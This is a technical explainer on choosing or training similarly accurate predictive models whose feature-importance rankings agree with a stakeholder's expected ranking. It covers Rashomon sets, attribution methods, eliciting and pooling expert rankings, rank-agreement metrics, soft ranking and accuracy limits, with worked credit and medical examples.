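# Choosing or Training Accurate Models Whose Explanations Match an Expected Feature Ranking

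## Why equally accurate models can rank features differently

A predictive model estimates an outcome, such as whether a borrower will default, from input variables called features, such as income, debt or payment history. On many datasets, quite different models reach about the same accuracy, often by relying on different features. Developers can therefore look among the models that predict well enough for one whose ranking of features by importance is close to what a doctor, a credit officer or another stakeholder expects.

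Suppose a lender has two models of loan default, and each classifies 73% of unseen applicants correctly. One relies mostly on income and the other on payment history. A loan officer who will work with the model expects payment history to rank first. The lender can choose the model that fits the officer's view without losing accuracy.

Real credit data show a similar pattern. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, trained seven kinds of model on 23 credit-history features from FICO, the American credit-scoring company. Six of the seven had a test accuracy between 72% and 74%, and the gaps between them were no larger than the variation from one test sample to the next. They also measured how much four of the models relied on three features. Each reliance figure below is the factor by which the model's loss (its average error) grows when that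 feature's values are scrambled, so 1.18 means an 18% rise and 1.00 means that the feature does not matter to the model.

| Model | Test accuracy | Outside risk score | Credit inquiries, last 6 months | Revolving credit in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 72.3% | 1.18 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Support vector machine | 72.7% | 1.15 | 1.01 | 1.12 |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.23 |
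| Two-layer additive risk model | 73.8% | 1.01 | 1.08 | 1.00 |

Revolving credit in use is by far the most important of the three features in the logistic regression. It has no importance in the additive model, even though the two models' accuracies are within a point of each other.

### Feature attributions and explainers

A feature attribution is a score for how much one feature contributes to a model's predictions. Attributions can be local, covering a single case such as one applicant, or global, covering a whole dataset. The two can differ because a feature that matters little overall may determine the prediction in a particular case. An explainer is a method that computes attributions, and five are relevant here.

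Permutation importance, the measure in the table above, is global. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) defines it as a ratio called model reliance, which is the model's expected loss when one feature carries no information divided by its normal expected loss. In practice, an analyst shuffles that feature's values among the cases, which keeps their distribution but breaks their link to the outcome. Some versions use the difference between the two losses instead.

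*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proposed SHAP, a local method, meaning that it explains one prediction at a time. It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. For example, suppose a model's average predicted risk is 20% and its prediction for one applicant is 40%. If the applicant's payment history is added first, the prediction rises from 20% to 35%, and income then raises it to 40%. In the opposite order, income raises it to 30% and payment history adds the last 10 points. SHAP averages over all orders, so payment history gets 12.5 points and income gets 7.5, which together account for the 20-point difference. With many features there are too many orders to compute, so software has to approximate the average.

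LIME is also local. It generates many altered copies of a case, records the model's prediction for each, and fits a small linear model to those predictions, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original (*Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016). The linear model's coefficients are the attributions. They describe the model being explained only near that one case, and if that model is strongly curved even there, possibly no linear fit describes it well.

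For neural networks the quickest attribution is the input gradient, the slope of the output with respect to each feature at the case in question. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) used it to map which pixels of an image affect the score for a class. A slope can mislead where the output has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function that climbs from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat from there on. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although x is the whole reason why the output is 1. Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the slopes along a straight line from a neutral baseline x′ to the actual input x:

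attribution of feature i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The attributions then sum to the difference between the model's output at the input and its output at the baseline.

None of these definitions is uniquely correct. For the function min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), integrated gradients give all the credit to x₁, while Shapley values split it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer to the other is somewhat subjective.

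To rank features from local scores, you summarize each feature's scores over the dataset and then sort the summaries. *Can we Agree?* (Poiret, Grigis and colleagues, 2023) uses a common summary, the mean of the absolute SHAP values, so that positive and negative contributions do not cancel. For example, mean scores of 0.42 for payment history, 0.31 for income and 0.09 for loan size become ranks 1, 2 and 3. The ranking drops the distances between scores, so a lead of 0.42 over 0.41 looks the same as a lead of 0.42 over 0.10. It also drops the direction of each effect.

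### The Rashomon set

Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, named this phenomenon the Rashomon effect, after the Kurosawa film in which four witnesses tell different stories about the same incident. His simplest illustration is a search for the best linear regression using five of 30 variables. There are about 140,000 possible combinations, and many of them usually come within 1% of the lowest error. Breiman gives three such equations, which together use 14 different variables, only one of which appears in more than one equation. He also trained a small neural network 100 times from different random starting weights and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error.

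Fisher and colleagues turned the observation into an object that one can study, the Rashomon set: all models of a given class that perform nearly as well as a reference model. In the form used here, with L for loss, M* for the reference model and ε for the tolerance, the set contains

all M with L(M) ≤ (1 + ε) L(M*)

If the reference model has a loss of 0.200 and the tolerance is 5%, every model with a loss of up to 0.210 belongs to the set. Fisher and colleagues add a fixed amount to the reference loss instead of a percentage. Their reference can be a rule already in use, such as an emergency room flowchart, even if it isn't the best model available.

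Which models count as near-optimal also depends on the class of models the analyst considers. In *CASHomon Sets*, Ewald, Binder and colleagues (2026) examined near-optimal models of reoffending among criminal defendants. Within decision trees alone, the importance of one feature about prior offences ranged from zero to the highest of any feature, with most trees near one extreme or the other. When the researchers searched across several model classes with a 5% tolerance, most models gave the same feature moderate importance. An analyst who looked only at trees would have misjudged how much most good models rely on that feature. According to the review in *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025), complete or approximate Rashomon sets exist for only some classes, including decision trees, risk scores and generalized additive models.

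When outcomes are partly random, as loan defaults are, many models can be about equally accurate, and the data cannot identify a single best one. Rudin and colleagues cite proofs for specific cases that noisier data tend to produce larger Rashomon sets. Small samples are another cause. On five public datasets, Poiret and colleagues found that SHAP explanations from near-optimal models varied widely below 128 samples and converged as the data grew.

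Correlated features are another cause, since a model can rely on either of two features that carry much the same information. For example, one model may rely more on income, while an equally good one relies more on the debt-to-income ratio. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved in *The Attribution Impossibility* that a ranking must either change between two such models or misdescribe one of them. The only alternative is to report a tie, which means the ranking no longer orders every feature.

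They trained 20 boosted-tree models on each of 77 public datasets, changing only the random seed. In 52 of the datasets, at least one pair of correlated features swapped places in the ranking in more than 10% of the models. They also simulated a lending process with 25 models and found that, for 43.2% of the 6,602 rejected applicants, the main reason for rejection depended on which model the lender used.

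Correlation alone is not enough to make rankings unstable. On real loans from the Lending Club platform, Caraker and colleagues found correlated features but no unstable pairs, because one feature in each pair was clearly more important. Even in synthetic data where income and the debt-to-income ratio were almost perfectly correlated, the two swapped places in only 8% of models. These figures probably understate how much rankings can differ, because retraining with new seeds samples only a small part of the Rashomon set. A deliberate search may find near-optimal models that ordinary training never reaches.

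### Three sources of disagreement

When a ranking differs from what someone expected, the explainer, the model or the person may be responsible.

Explainers can rank the same model's features differently. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) applied six explainers to a neural network with seven features. For 10 of the 15 pairs of explainers, the rank correlation was negative in multiple cases, meaning the two rankings were partly reversed.

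The same researchers interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several explainers on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. Eighteen looked carefully at the order of the top features, and 16 checked the order of particular pairs. One said of loan approvals, "I often check if salary is more important than credit score." All but one thought that the raw scores of different explainers were not comparable, which is a good practical reason to work with ranks. In a separate online survey, 86% of responses showed that practitioners either settled disagreements by arbitrary rules, such as picking a favourite explainer, or did not know how to settle them. The samples are small and the interviews covered explanations of single predictions, so the study shows that practitioners care about order, but not that they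 want to choose models by it.

Models can rank features differently even under the same explainer, as in the FICO table, where every row uses the same measure. Software has begun to show users these differences. *Equally Good, Yet Different* (2026) presents a dashboard for automated model search with a heatmap of the top three features of every near-optimal model, except some complex ensembles for which the underlying software doesn't provide feature importances.

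People also disagree about how features should rank. A credit officer may put payment history first while a colleague in risk management puts total debt first, and no single ranking can match both. *EXAGREE* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) calls this "stakeholder disagreement" and uses "technical disagreement" for differences that come from explainers or models.

A lender who wants payment history ranked first could try different explainers until one ranks it there, but every applicant would still get the same decision from the same model. Switching to a model that relies more on payment history changes how the lender makes decisions.

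### The task as a constrained problem

In words, the task is to find the model whose feature ranking agrees best with the expected ranking, among all models whose loss stays under a set limit. As a formula, close to the one that Li and colleagues give:

maximise over M: agreement(expected ranking, ranking of M)
subject to: L(M) ≤ τ

Here τ is the highest acceptable loss, for instance (1 + ε) L(M*), and the same explainer, fixed beforehand, produces every candidate model's feature ranking. Agreement with the expected ranking is measured by a number such as Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. Ordinary training minimises loss, whereas here a model only needs a loss of at most τ, and reducing it further brings no benefit.

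Suppose that all four FICO models in the table meet the limit, and that a credit officer expects revolving credit in use to rank first, followed by the outside risk score and then recent inquiries. The additive model has the highest accuracy but ranks the three features in the reverse order. Logistic regression is the closest match, with revolving credit first and the other two tied, but its accuracy is 0.7 percentage points lower. A perfect match may not exist, because some orders occur in no model within the limit.

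An explanation is plausible to the extent that it agrees with the expected ranking, and faithful to the extent that it reflects what the model relies on. The formula rewards only plausibility, so faithfulness needs a separate check.

### Who wants such a match

Doctors, credit officers and the people a model is used to assess usually have views about which features should matter. *Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders* (Bhatt, Andrus and colleagues, 2020) reports on a workshop of 33 developers, designers, lawyers and policymakers. A recurring theme was that people check whether an explanation fits their own understanding. In medicine, this can affect whether clinicians use a model sensibly. One healthcare participant said that clinicians must understand how a diagnostic model works, and when it fails, before they feel comfortable overruling it.

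Comparing a model's explanations with expectations can also reveal errors that its accuracy does not. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a classifier that distinguished online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. Its explanations showed that it relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. Anyone who knew the subject could see that it would fail on other text. This is the best argument for taking expected rankings seriously, although it supports rejecting absurd models more strongly than it supports adjusting the order of sensible features.

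Feature rankings matter legally in American consumer lending because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give rejected applicants reasons. A model whose main reasons match established credit practice should be easier to defend to a reviewer. When two features keep swapping places in the ranking, however, Caraker and colleagues advise lenders to report them as interchangeable risk drivers rather than force an order.

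Fisher and colleagues hope that some well-performing models give a variable the same importance it has in the process that generated the data, and a scientist with a sound theory may want to work with one of those models. But the Rashomon effect implies that analysts cannot tell from the data which model generated them, as Rudin (2025) notes in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*. If a researcher picks an accurate model because it ranks features as the theory predicts, this shows that the theory is compatible with good prediction, but the ranking is not further evidence for the theory because the researcher selected the model for it.

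## Recording the expected ranking and scoring a model against it

The constrained problem requires an expected ranking and a measure of how well a model's ranking agrees with it, and the training data cannot supply either. The workshop that Bhatt and colleagues report on left open how to express a stakeholder's feedback mathematically. Researchers, mostly in medicine, have used quite different methods to get feature rankings from experts.

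### What to ask the stakeholder

A doctor may call a feature important because it causes the outcome or because it helps to predict it. *Learning Latent Space Representations to Predict Patient Outcomes* describes a model of death risk that gave high scores to patients with a prescription for a scopolamine patch. Doctors prescribe the patch to terminally ill patients to reduce airway secretions, so it is a sign of palliative care and not a cause of death. A doctor might rank it near the top as a predictor but would rank it last as a cause. Since attributions describe what a model uses to predict, doctors should be asked how much each feature helps to predict the outcome.

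It should also specify whether the ranking applies to one case or to the whole population. In the same study, five physicians rated the clinical relevance of 30 features from 1 to 5. For features drawn from one patient's record, their ratings had an average correlation of 0.58 with the best model's attributions. For features ranked across the whole population, the correlations were negative, between −0.19 and −0.43 depending on the type of feature. The researchers think this is because many serious risk factors are rare and so add little to a population-wide total.

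The next choice is the form of the answer.

| Format | What the person does | Answers for 20 features |
|---|---|---|
| Full order | Picks the most important feature, then the next, and so on | 19 |
| Top-k list | Names only the k most important features | 5, if k = 5 |
| Pairwise statements | Says which of two features matters more | up to 190 |
| Ratings | Scores each feature, for example from 1 to 5 | 20 |
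| Signs | Says whether a higher value should raise or lower the prediction | up to 20 |

Alexander and Mortveit (2026) compare several of these formats in *A Mathematical Optimization Approach for Expert-Informed Bayesian Best Subset Selection*. They note that a full order of p features takes p − 1 decisions, whereas comparing every pair takes p(p − 1)/2. These counts understate the work of ordering, though, because the first pick requires weighing all 20 features at once. Each pairwise question is easier, but the answers may be inconsistent. For example, an officer may put income above debt, debt above loan size and loan size above income, which no single order can represent.

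A top-k list is often enough. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, and 21 of them called the set of top features the most critical information in an explanation. They typically looked at the top five to ten. Rating features on a five-level scale is quick but produces many ties when there are 30 features.

People also need a way to say they have no opinion. In *Improving drug sensitivity predictions in precision medicine through active expert knowledge elicitation*, Sundin, Peltola and colleagues (2017) asked two specialists in multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, for their opinions on 2,016 pairs of a drug and a genetic feature. The senior researcher answered "I don't know" for 88% of the pairs and the doctoral candidate for 78%. If the form had required a full ranking, most of the ranking would have been guesswork.

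"No opinion" also differs from "equally important", which is an expectation that a model can violate. In Alexander and Mortveit's pairwise format, a blank can mean either, so a form that records them separately is better. A top-k list is similarly ambiguous, because the person may consider a missing feature unimportant or may never have assessed it.

The direction of a feature's effect can matter more than its rank. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025) gives an example from prostate cancer, where clinicians expect that predicted survival won't rise with cancer stage, all else being equal. A neural network and a boosted-tree model both violated this. Either model could still rank stage first, as a doctor might want, while using it in the wrong direction. In the myeloma study, the prediction error stayed at 0.93 with only the senior researcher's answers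 about relevance, and fell to 0.86 when the direction of the effects was added. That study used expert knowledge to improve predictions for 51 patients, not to match a ranking, but it suggests that experts have useful knowledge about direction.

Long questionnaires are a burden, and classic elicitation methods assume an expert with statistical training or a facilitator to help, according to *Human-in-the-loop Active Covariance Learning for Improving Prediction in Small Data Sets* (2019). Sundin and colleagues instead let an algorithm choose each question. In simulations with the experts' recorded answers, their two algorithms reached half of the possible improvement with, on average, 23% and 32% as many questions as random selection. Li and colleagues let users state their preferences in ordinary language through a language-model interface.

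Whatever the format, the person should answer before seeing any candidate model's explanation, because the explanation may change the answer. The five physicians did not know how the model had ranked the features. Sundin and colleagues' experts had already seen the patient data, so the researchers could only tell them to answer from prior knowledge. For later work, the researchers planned to recruit people who had not seen the data.

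### How far experts agree with one another

When specialists disagree, a very close match to one of them may mean little. Five physicians rated the features of one patient, and the correlation between pairs of physicians ranged from 0.49 to 0.88, with a mean of about 0.7. Much of the disagreement came from one physician, who gave a 2 to lactulose enemas and to encephalopathy when everyone else gave at least a 4. The other four had a mean correlation of 0.78. The best model's average of 0.58 is well below the maximum of 1 but not far below the agreement among the physicians.

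For more than two rankings the usual summary is Kendall's W. *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025) applies it to the feature rankings of models in a Rashomon set, and it works the same way for people. With n people and p features,

W = 12S / (n²(p³ − p))

where S is the sum of squared differences between each feature's rank total and the average total. W is 1 if everyone gives the same order and 0 if the rank totals are all equal.

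*TabAgent* (2026), a paper on replacing parts of AI agents with cheap classifiers, reports a W of 0.76 for three annotators who each ranked 15 to 25 features for every app, with ties allowed. This figure is on a different scale from the physicians' 0.7, so the two can't be compared directly. Three random rankings have an average W of 0.33. Without ties, a W of 0.76 among three people corresponds to an average rank correlation of 0.64 between pairs.

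Experts tend to agree more after discussion. In *On the Reliability of Code Comprehension Proxies* (2026), experts ranked snippets of computer code over several rounds by how hard they are to understand. The organisers encouraged consensus but did not require it, to avoid biasing the final rankings. The experts ordered the 28 possible pairs of snippets more consistently in later rounds. Some of this increase may come from deference to a confident colleague, so the first-round answers are worth keeping too.

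Other studies don't measure disagreement among experts. In *Can Physician Judgment Enhance Model Trustworthiness?* (2023), physicians ranked 18 items of clinical information by consensus, which gives a single order. *Temporal Fusion Nexus* (2026) compares a model of kidney graft loss with one clinician's ratings and finds a rank correlation of 0.62. With only one rater, we can't tell whether the main mismatch, over leukocyte count, is peculiar to the model or to the clinician.

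Written guidelines offer a partial check on experts' views of which features matter. In *Evaluating Explanatory Capabilities of Machine Learning Models in Medical Diagnostics* (2024), those views had a similarity of 0.82 to the guidelines. It is less clear whether people's judgements are more stable than models'. In *Can Causality Cure Confusion Caused By Correlation (in Software Analytics)?*, Rayegan and Menzies (2026) plan to compare the stability of experts' causal judgements with that of decision trees, but they have no results yet.

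### Pooling several rankings

The simplest way to combine rankings is to average each feature's ranks and sort the features by average. When everyone ranks every feature, this gives the same order as the Borda count, in which a feature earns more points the higher each person places it. Ratings can be combined the same way. In *Evaluation of the Need for Intensive Care in Children With Pneumonia*, three physicians scored features on a five-point scale, and the researchers sorted the features by average score.

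One unusual opinion can move an average a long way. Suppose three credit officers rank four features:

| Feature | Officer 1 | Officer 2 | Officer 3 | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2.0 |
| Income | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Total debt | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2.3 |
| Loan size | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3.7 |

Payment history and income have the same mean rank, although two of the three officers put payment history first. The Kemeny ranking avoids this tie by choosing the order with the fewest total pairwise disagreements with the officers' individual rankings. Here that order is payment history, income, total debt, loan size.

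Finding a Kemeny ranking is hard for long lists. Even verifying that a given order is a Kemeny ranking is coNP-complete, as *Consensus ranking by quantum annealing* (2025) notes, so no fast general method is known. For ten features, a computer can try all 3.6 million orders.

The way a method handles incomplete rankings can change the pooled order. *LLMs Judge Themselves* (2025), which pools rankings that language models give one another, has an example with six candidates in which one evaluator ranked only some of them. Two candidates changed places between a method that discarded the incomplete ranking and one that used it. Incomplete rankings can also distort averages. If a doctor has assessed only two of 20 features, the less important one gets rank 2, which looks high although the doctor placed it last. Alexander and Mortveit therefore rescale each person's ranks to the number of features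 that person assessed, and move a feature's pooled score towards neutral when few people assessed it.

Their methods for other formats also have weaknesses. They pool pairwise statements by each feature's win rate, the share of its comparisons that it won, so a feature that people compared only with weak rivals will look strong. For probabilities, they treat each expert as casting a random vote and compute the chance of a majority. If three experts each give a feature a 0.8 probability of being relevant, the pooled probability rises to 0.90. That is reasonable if the experts judge independently, but colleagues who trained on the same textbooks do not. A probability of relevance also doesn't measure importance, since an expert can be certain that a feature matters only slightly.

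Pooling rankings makes sense if the experts are all trying to estimate one correct order, as the Kemeny method assumes. Five cardiologists judging what predicts heart failure probably are. A credit officer and a consumer advocate may not be, because they can agree on the facts and still want a model to rely on different features. If their rankings are exact opposites, averaging them produces a tie between all the features, which neither of them asked for.

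Li and colleagues look for a separate model to match each stakeholder's ranking. This suits a scientist exploring explanations, but a lender cannot easily use two models for the same loan, because the decision would then depend on whose model the lender ran. The lender can instead score each candidate model against both rankings and show both scores.

### Agreement metrics

Krishna and colleagues proposed six metrics for comparing two explanations, based on what the data scientists told them. The same metrics can compare a person's expected ranking with a model's. In the table below, k is the length of the top list, d is the difference between a feature's expected rank and its rank in the model, C is the number of feature pairs the two rankings put in the same order, and D is the number they put in opposite orders. The formulas assume no ties. The last column gives the average score of a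 model that ranks the features at random.

| Metric | Definition | Random average |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k feature agreement | features in both top-k lists ÷ k | k/p |
| Rank agreement | features in both lists with the same rank ÷ k | 1/p |
| Sign agreement | features in both lists with the same sign ÷ k | k/(2p), if signs are random too |
| Signed rank agreement | features in both lists with the same rank and sign ÷ k | 1/(2p), if signs are random too |
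| Pairwise rank agreement | C ÷ [p(p − 1)/2] | 1/2 |
| Spearman's ρ | 1 − 6Σd² ÷ [p(p² − 1)] | 0 |
| Kendall's τ | (C − D) ÷ [p(p − 1)/2] | 0 |

Kendall's τ, which is not among the six, equals twice the pairwise rank agreement minus one when there are no ties, so selecting by either measure gives the same model. Pairwise rank agreement also works with incomplete answers. If an officer made only eight pairwise statements, the score is the share of those eight that the model satisfies. Such statements can also form a graph, which some training methods use directly.

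Spearman's ρ squares the rank differences, so it penalises one large displacement more than several small ones. If the expected order is 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, a model with ranks 5, 1, 2, 3, 4 moves the most important feature to last place, while a model with ranks 3, 2, 1, 5, 4 moves no feature more than two places. Both models reverse four of the ten pairs, so τ is 0.2 for both, but ρ is 0 for the first and 0.5 for the second. Neither measure gives extra weight to the top of the list, so swapping the last two features lowers either score as much as swapping the first two.

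Ranks also omit the signs of effects. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of two explanations with a Spearman correlation of 1.00 and a Pearson correlation of −0.83. The effect sizes are in the same order, but some effects have opposite signs. When a stakeholder has stated signs, the score should include a sign metric as well as ρ.

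### How the choice of metric changes the winner

Suppose a credit officer expects payment history, income, total debt, length of employment and loan size to rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. Model A gives them ranks 1, 3, 2, 5, 4 and model B gives them 2, 1, 3, 5, 4. In both models, four features are one place away from their expected ranks, so Σd² is 4 and ρ is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Both reverse two of the ten pairs, so τ is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6.

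| Metric | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman's ρ | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Kendall's τ | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Top-1 feature agreement | 1.0 | 0 |
| Top-2 feature agreement | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Top-2 rank agreement | 0.5 | 0 |
| Top-3 feature agreement | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Top-3 rank agreement | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Model B has the expected two features at the top but in the wrong order. Model A has the right feature first and the wrong one second. By feature agreement, A scores higher for k = 1, B scores higher for k = 2, and they tie for k = 3. An analyst who already preferred either model could find a metric to justify choosing it.

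The analyst should therefore choose the metric and k according to what the stakeholder cares about, before scoring any model. A is the better match if the officer insists only that payment history comes first, while B is better if the lender will tell applicants the two main reasons for a decision in no particular order. For a stakeholder who ranked all the features and cares about the whole order, ρ or τ is a reasonable default, and a further criterion can break ties like this one. Li and colleagues, who use ρ, note that different rankings with the same score can represent different compromises.

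### Chance levels

Random rankings have an average ρ of 0, but individual values vary widely when there are few features. The standard deviation is 1/√(p − 1), which is 0.5 for five features, 0.41 for seven and 0.23 for 20. So a ρ of 0.4 is unremarkable with seven features but fairly unusual with 20. Values of τ vary less, with a standard deviation of 0.32 for seven features and 0.16 for 20, so a τ is stronger evidence of agreement than a ρ of the same size.

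Even the ρ of 0.8 in the example can arise by chance, since eight of the 120 possible orders of five features, or one in 15, have a ρ of at least 0.8. Searching through many models makes a high score by luck more likely. Among 100 random orders of seven features, the best usually has a ρ above 0.8. The rankings of real models are not random, so this is only a rough guide, but the best score in a large pool deserves less confidence than the same score from a single model.

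Top-k metrics can be high by chance when k is close to the number of features. Krishna and colleagues used k = 5 on a dataset with seven features. Two lists of five out of seven must share at least three features, so feature agreement cannot fall below 0.6, and random rankings average 0.71. Rank agreement between random rankings averages only 0.14 with seven features and 0.05 with 20. This difference in chance agreement could explain part of their finding that explainers disagree more on a credit dataset with 20 features than on the one with seven. They suggest a similar reason, that more features allow more possible orders.

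### Ties and unstable ranks

Models often produce ties, especially when they ignore several features and give them an attribution of zero. Tied features usually get the average of the ranks they would otherwise fill, and Schwarzschild and colleagues follow this convention. The short formula in the table is not exact when there are ties, so Spearman's ρ is computed as the ordinary correlation between the two lists of ranks.

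In the FICO example, the logistic regression ranked revolving credit first, as the officer expected, but tied the other two features. Its ranks are 1, 2.5 and 2.5 against an expected 1, 2 and 3, so ρ is 0.87. Software that breaks ties by column order would report 1.0 or 0.5, depending on which column came first. Pairwise rank agreement, as Krishna and colleagues define it, also depends on feature order, because it records only whether the first feature of each pair outranks the second. On this measure, the logistic regression scores 1.0 or 0.67, depending on the order.

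Near-ties are harder to notice, and a slightly different sample of cases may reverse them. Resampling shows how often this happens. In *Machine learning prediction of oxygen therapy in pediatric Mycoplasma pneumoniae pneumonia*, researchers drew 100 resamples from a training set of 165 cases and ranked features by SHAP in each. The five leading features each stayed in the top five in at least 98 resamples. This is good evidence that the same features lead, but it doesn't show that their order is stable, since the five could have changed places every time. For an agreement score, an analyst should recompute ρ in each resample and report its range.

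To find out how well the data determine a finished model's ranking, the analyst should keep the model fixed and resample the cases, and also vary the shuffles if the explainer is permutation importance. Retraining on each resample instead tests whether the next version of the model will still match the expected ranking. That can be a much harder test when features are correlated, because retraining may shift importance from one feature to another.

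Some methods aim for a stable ranking from the start. In *Top-k Feature Importance Ranking*, Chen, Tang and Allen (2025) train many models on random subsets of both the cases and the features, then average each feature's rank over the models that included it. Correlated features often appear without each other in these subsets, which makes the average steadier. A second version repeatedly drops the less promising half of the features and ranks the rest again. The procedure requires distinct ranks only within the top k and permits ties below it, which is also sensible for expected rankings. But the average describes many models, so it cannot replace the ranking of the one model that a lender will use. Chen and colleagues also cite work by Neuhof and Benjamini that puts confidence intervals around ranks, which is better suited to scoring a single model.

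Correlated features also affect the choice of metric. *Evaluation of Popular XAI Applied to Clinical Prediction Models* (2023) reports that a clinical adviser considered top-feature overlap uninformative for vital signs, because they depend on one another and the top features vary. The adviser preferred rank correlation across all features. With rank correlation, a small swap at the edge of the top list no longer counts as a complete miss, but correlated features that trade places still change ρ. Another remedy is to group correlated features. If a credit officer ranks "ability to repay" as one item, and the explainer shuffles income and the debt-to-income ratio together, it no longer matters which of the two the model uses.

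### The effect of changing the explainer

An agreement score depends on both the model and the explainer. *Logistic regression withstands comparison with machine learning*, a study of models that predict whether thyroid nodules are malignant, ranked the features of one logistic regression by SHAP and by standardised coefficients, and the two rankings had a ρ of 0.85. The SHAP rankings of the logistic regression and a boosted-tree model had a ρ of 0.88, so changing the explainer altered the ranking about as much as switching to the boosted-tree model did. The SHAP rankings of the logistic regression and a random forest agreed less, with a ρ of 0.69.

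Different explainers can also produce similarly poor matches for the same model. In the medical diagnostics study that compared experts with guidelines, four explainers applied to one decision tree produced rankings with low similarity to the experts' ranking, between 0.26 and 0.34. For a boosted-tree model, the similarity was 0.58 with SHAP and 0.70 with another explainer. The researchers attribute the difference between the two models to the boosted trees spreading importance over more features. The choice of model mattered more than the choice of explainer here, but the 0.12 gap between explainers on the boosted-tree model is still larger than many differences between candidate models.

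*Elucidating Discrepancy in Explanations of Predictive Models Developed using EMR* (2023) compares lists of top predictors with those that experts had suggested. The lists from SHAP and from a method for neural networks each included at least three of the experts' predictors, while the list from a regression's coefficients included only one. Because the coefficients describe only the regression, the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the explainer from the effect of the model.

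Even when the whole search uses one explainer, it takes little extra work to score the finalists again with a second one and check whether their order holds. If model A leads model B by 0.05 with SHAP but trails it with permutation importance, these scores provide little reason to prefer either.

### Giving ranks a gradient

The scores are enough to select from a list of finished models, but searching for a better model with gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, also needs a measure of how a small change in the model would change the agreement. Ranks don't provide one because their gradient is zero except where two attributions are equal, and there the ranks change abruptly. For example, if payment history, income and loan size have attributions of 0.42, 0.31 and 0.09, raising income's to 0.32 changes none of the ranks.

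Soft ranking replaces the jump with a smooth transition. A feature's rank is one plus the number of features with larger attributions, and a simple soft version counts those features by degrees:

soft rank of feature i = 1 + Σⱼ≠ᵢ σ((aⱼ − aᵢ)/t)

Here a is the absolute attribution, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) rises from 0 to 1, and t sets how gradual the transition is. With t = 0.1, the three features have soft ranks of 1.29, 1.85 and 2.86. Raising income's attribution to 0.32 now improves its soft rank from 1.85 to 1.82, which gives an optimiser a gradient to follow. With t = 0.01, the soft ranks are almost exactly 1, 2 and 3, but the gradient has nearly vanished again. Schwarzschild and colleagues use the torchsort package, which computes soft ranks by another method.

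Li and colleagues use differentiable sorting networks. An ordinary sorting network follows a fixed sequence of comparisons, each of which swaps the contents of two positions if they are in the wrong order. The differentiable version keeps the sequence but makes each swap partial. When comparing 0.42 with 0.31 at t = 0.1, it would assign payment history to the higher position with a weight of 0.75 and income with a weight of 0.25. After the last comparison, every feature has a set of weights over the final positions, and the weighted average of those positions is its soft rank. Some curves can produce gradients that point the wrong way, so Li and colleagues use a monotone version that prevents this. They add a separate penalty for wrong signs when the stakeholder cares about direction.

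Either method works only if the attributions change smoothly with the model's parameters. Schwarzschild and colleagues chose input gradients and integrated gradients for training partly for this reason. A soft score is only an approximation, so the final comparison between models should use exact ranks.

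## Setting the accuracy limit and finding which rankings it allows

With an expected ranking and a way to score agreement, a developer still has to decide how much accuracy to give up for a better match. The constrained problem does this by setting a fixed limit on the loss. Two other common formulations can yield different models from the same candidates.

### Three formulations

Let D be a model's disagreement with the expected ranking, for example 1 − ρ, so that lower is better for both D and the loss L.

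| Formulation | What the developer sets | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hard limit: minimise D subject to L ≤ τ | The highest acceptable loss, τ | One model within the limit |
| Weighted sum: minimise L + λD | The weight of disagreement, λ | One model, whose loss is known only after training |
| Two-objective search | Nothing in advance | A Pareto front: all the models that no other model beats on one objective without losing on the other |

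A Lagrange multiplier links the hard limit to the weighted sum. To solve the hard-limit problem, one can move the limit into the objective with a multiplier μ and minimise

D + μ(L − τ)

The term μτ is constant, and dividing by μ doesn't change which model is best, so this is the same as minimising L + (1/μ)D, which makes the matching weight λ = 1/μ. The multiplier is the rate at which disagreement falls as the limit rises. If μ is 10, raising the limit by 0.001 lowers D by about 0.01, and the matching weight is 0.1. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, prove that in convex problems with such a multiplier, the solution to the constrained problem also minimises the weighted sum. But the developer rarely knows the multiplier beforehand.

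In non-convex problems there may be no matching weight at all. Suppose a lender has three models, and the one with the lowest loss is the reference:

| Model | Loss | ρ | D = 1 − ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.200 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Q | 0.208 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| R | 0.220 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

With a 5% tolerance, the limit is 0.210 and the best permitted model is Q. No weighted sum selects Q, because Q scores better than P only if λ is above 0.04 and better than R only if λ is below 0.024. As λ grows, the choice switches directly from P to R, and R exceeds the limit. All three models are on the Pareto front, but on a plot of D against L, Q lies above the straight line from P to R, and weighted sums select only points on the lower convex edge.

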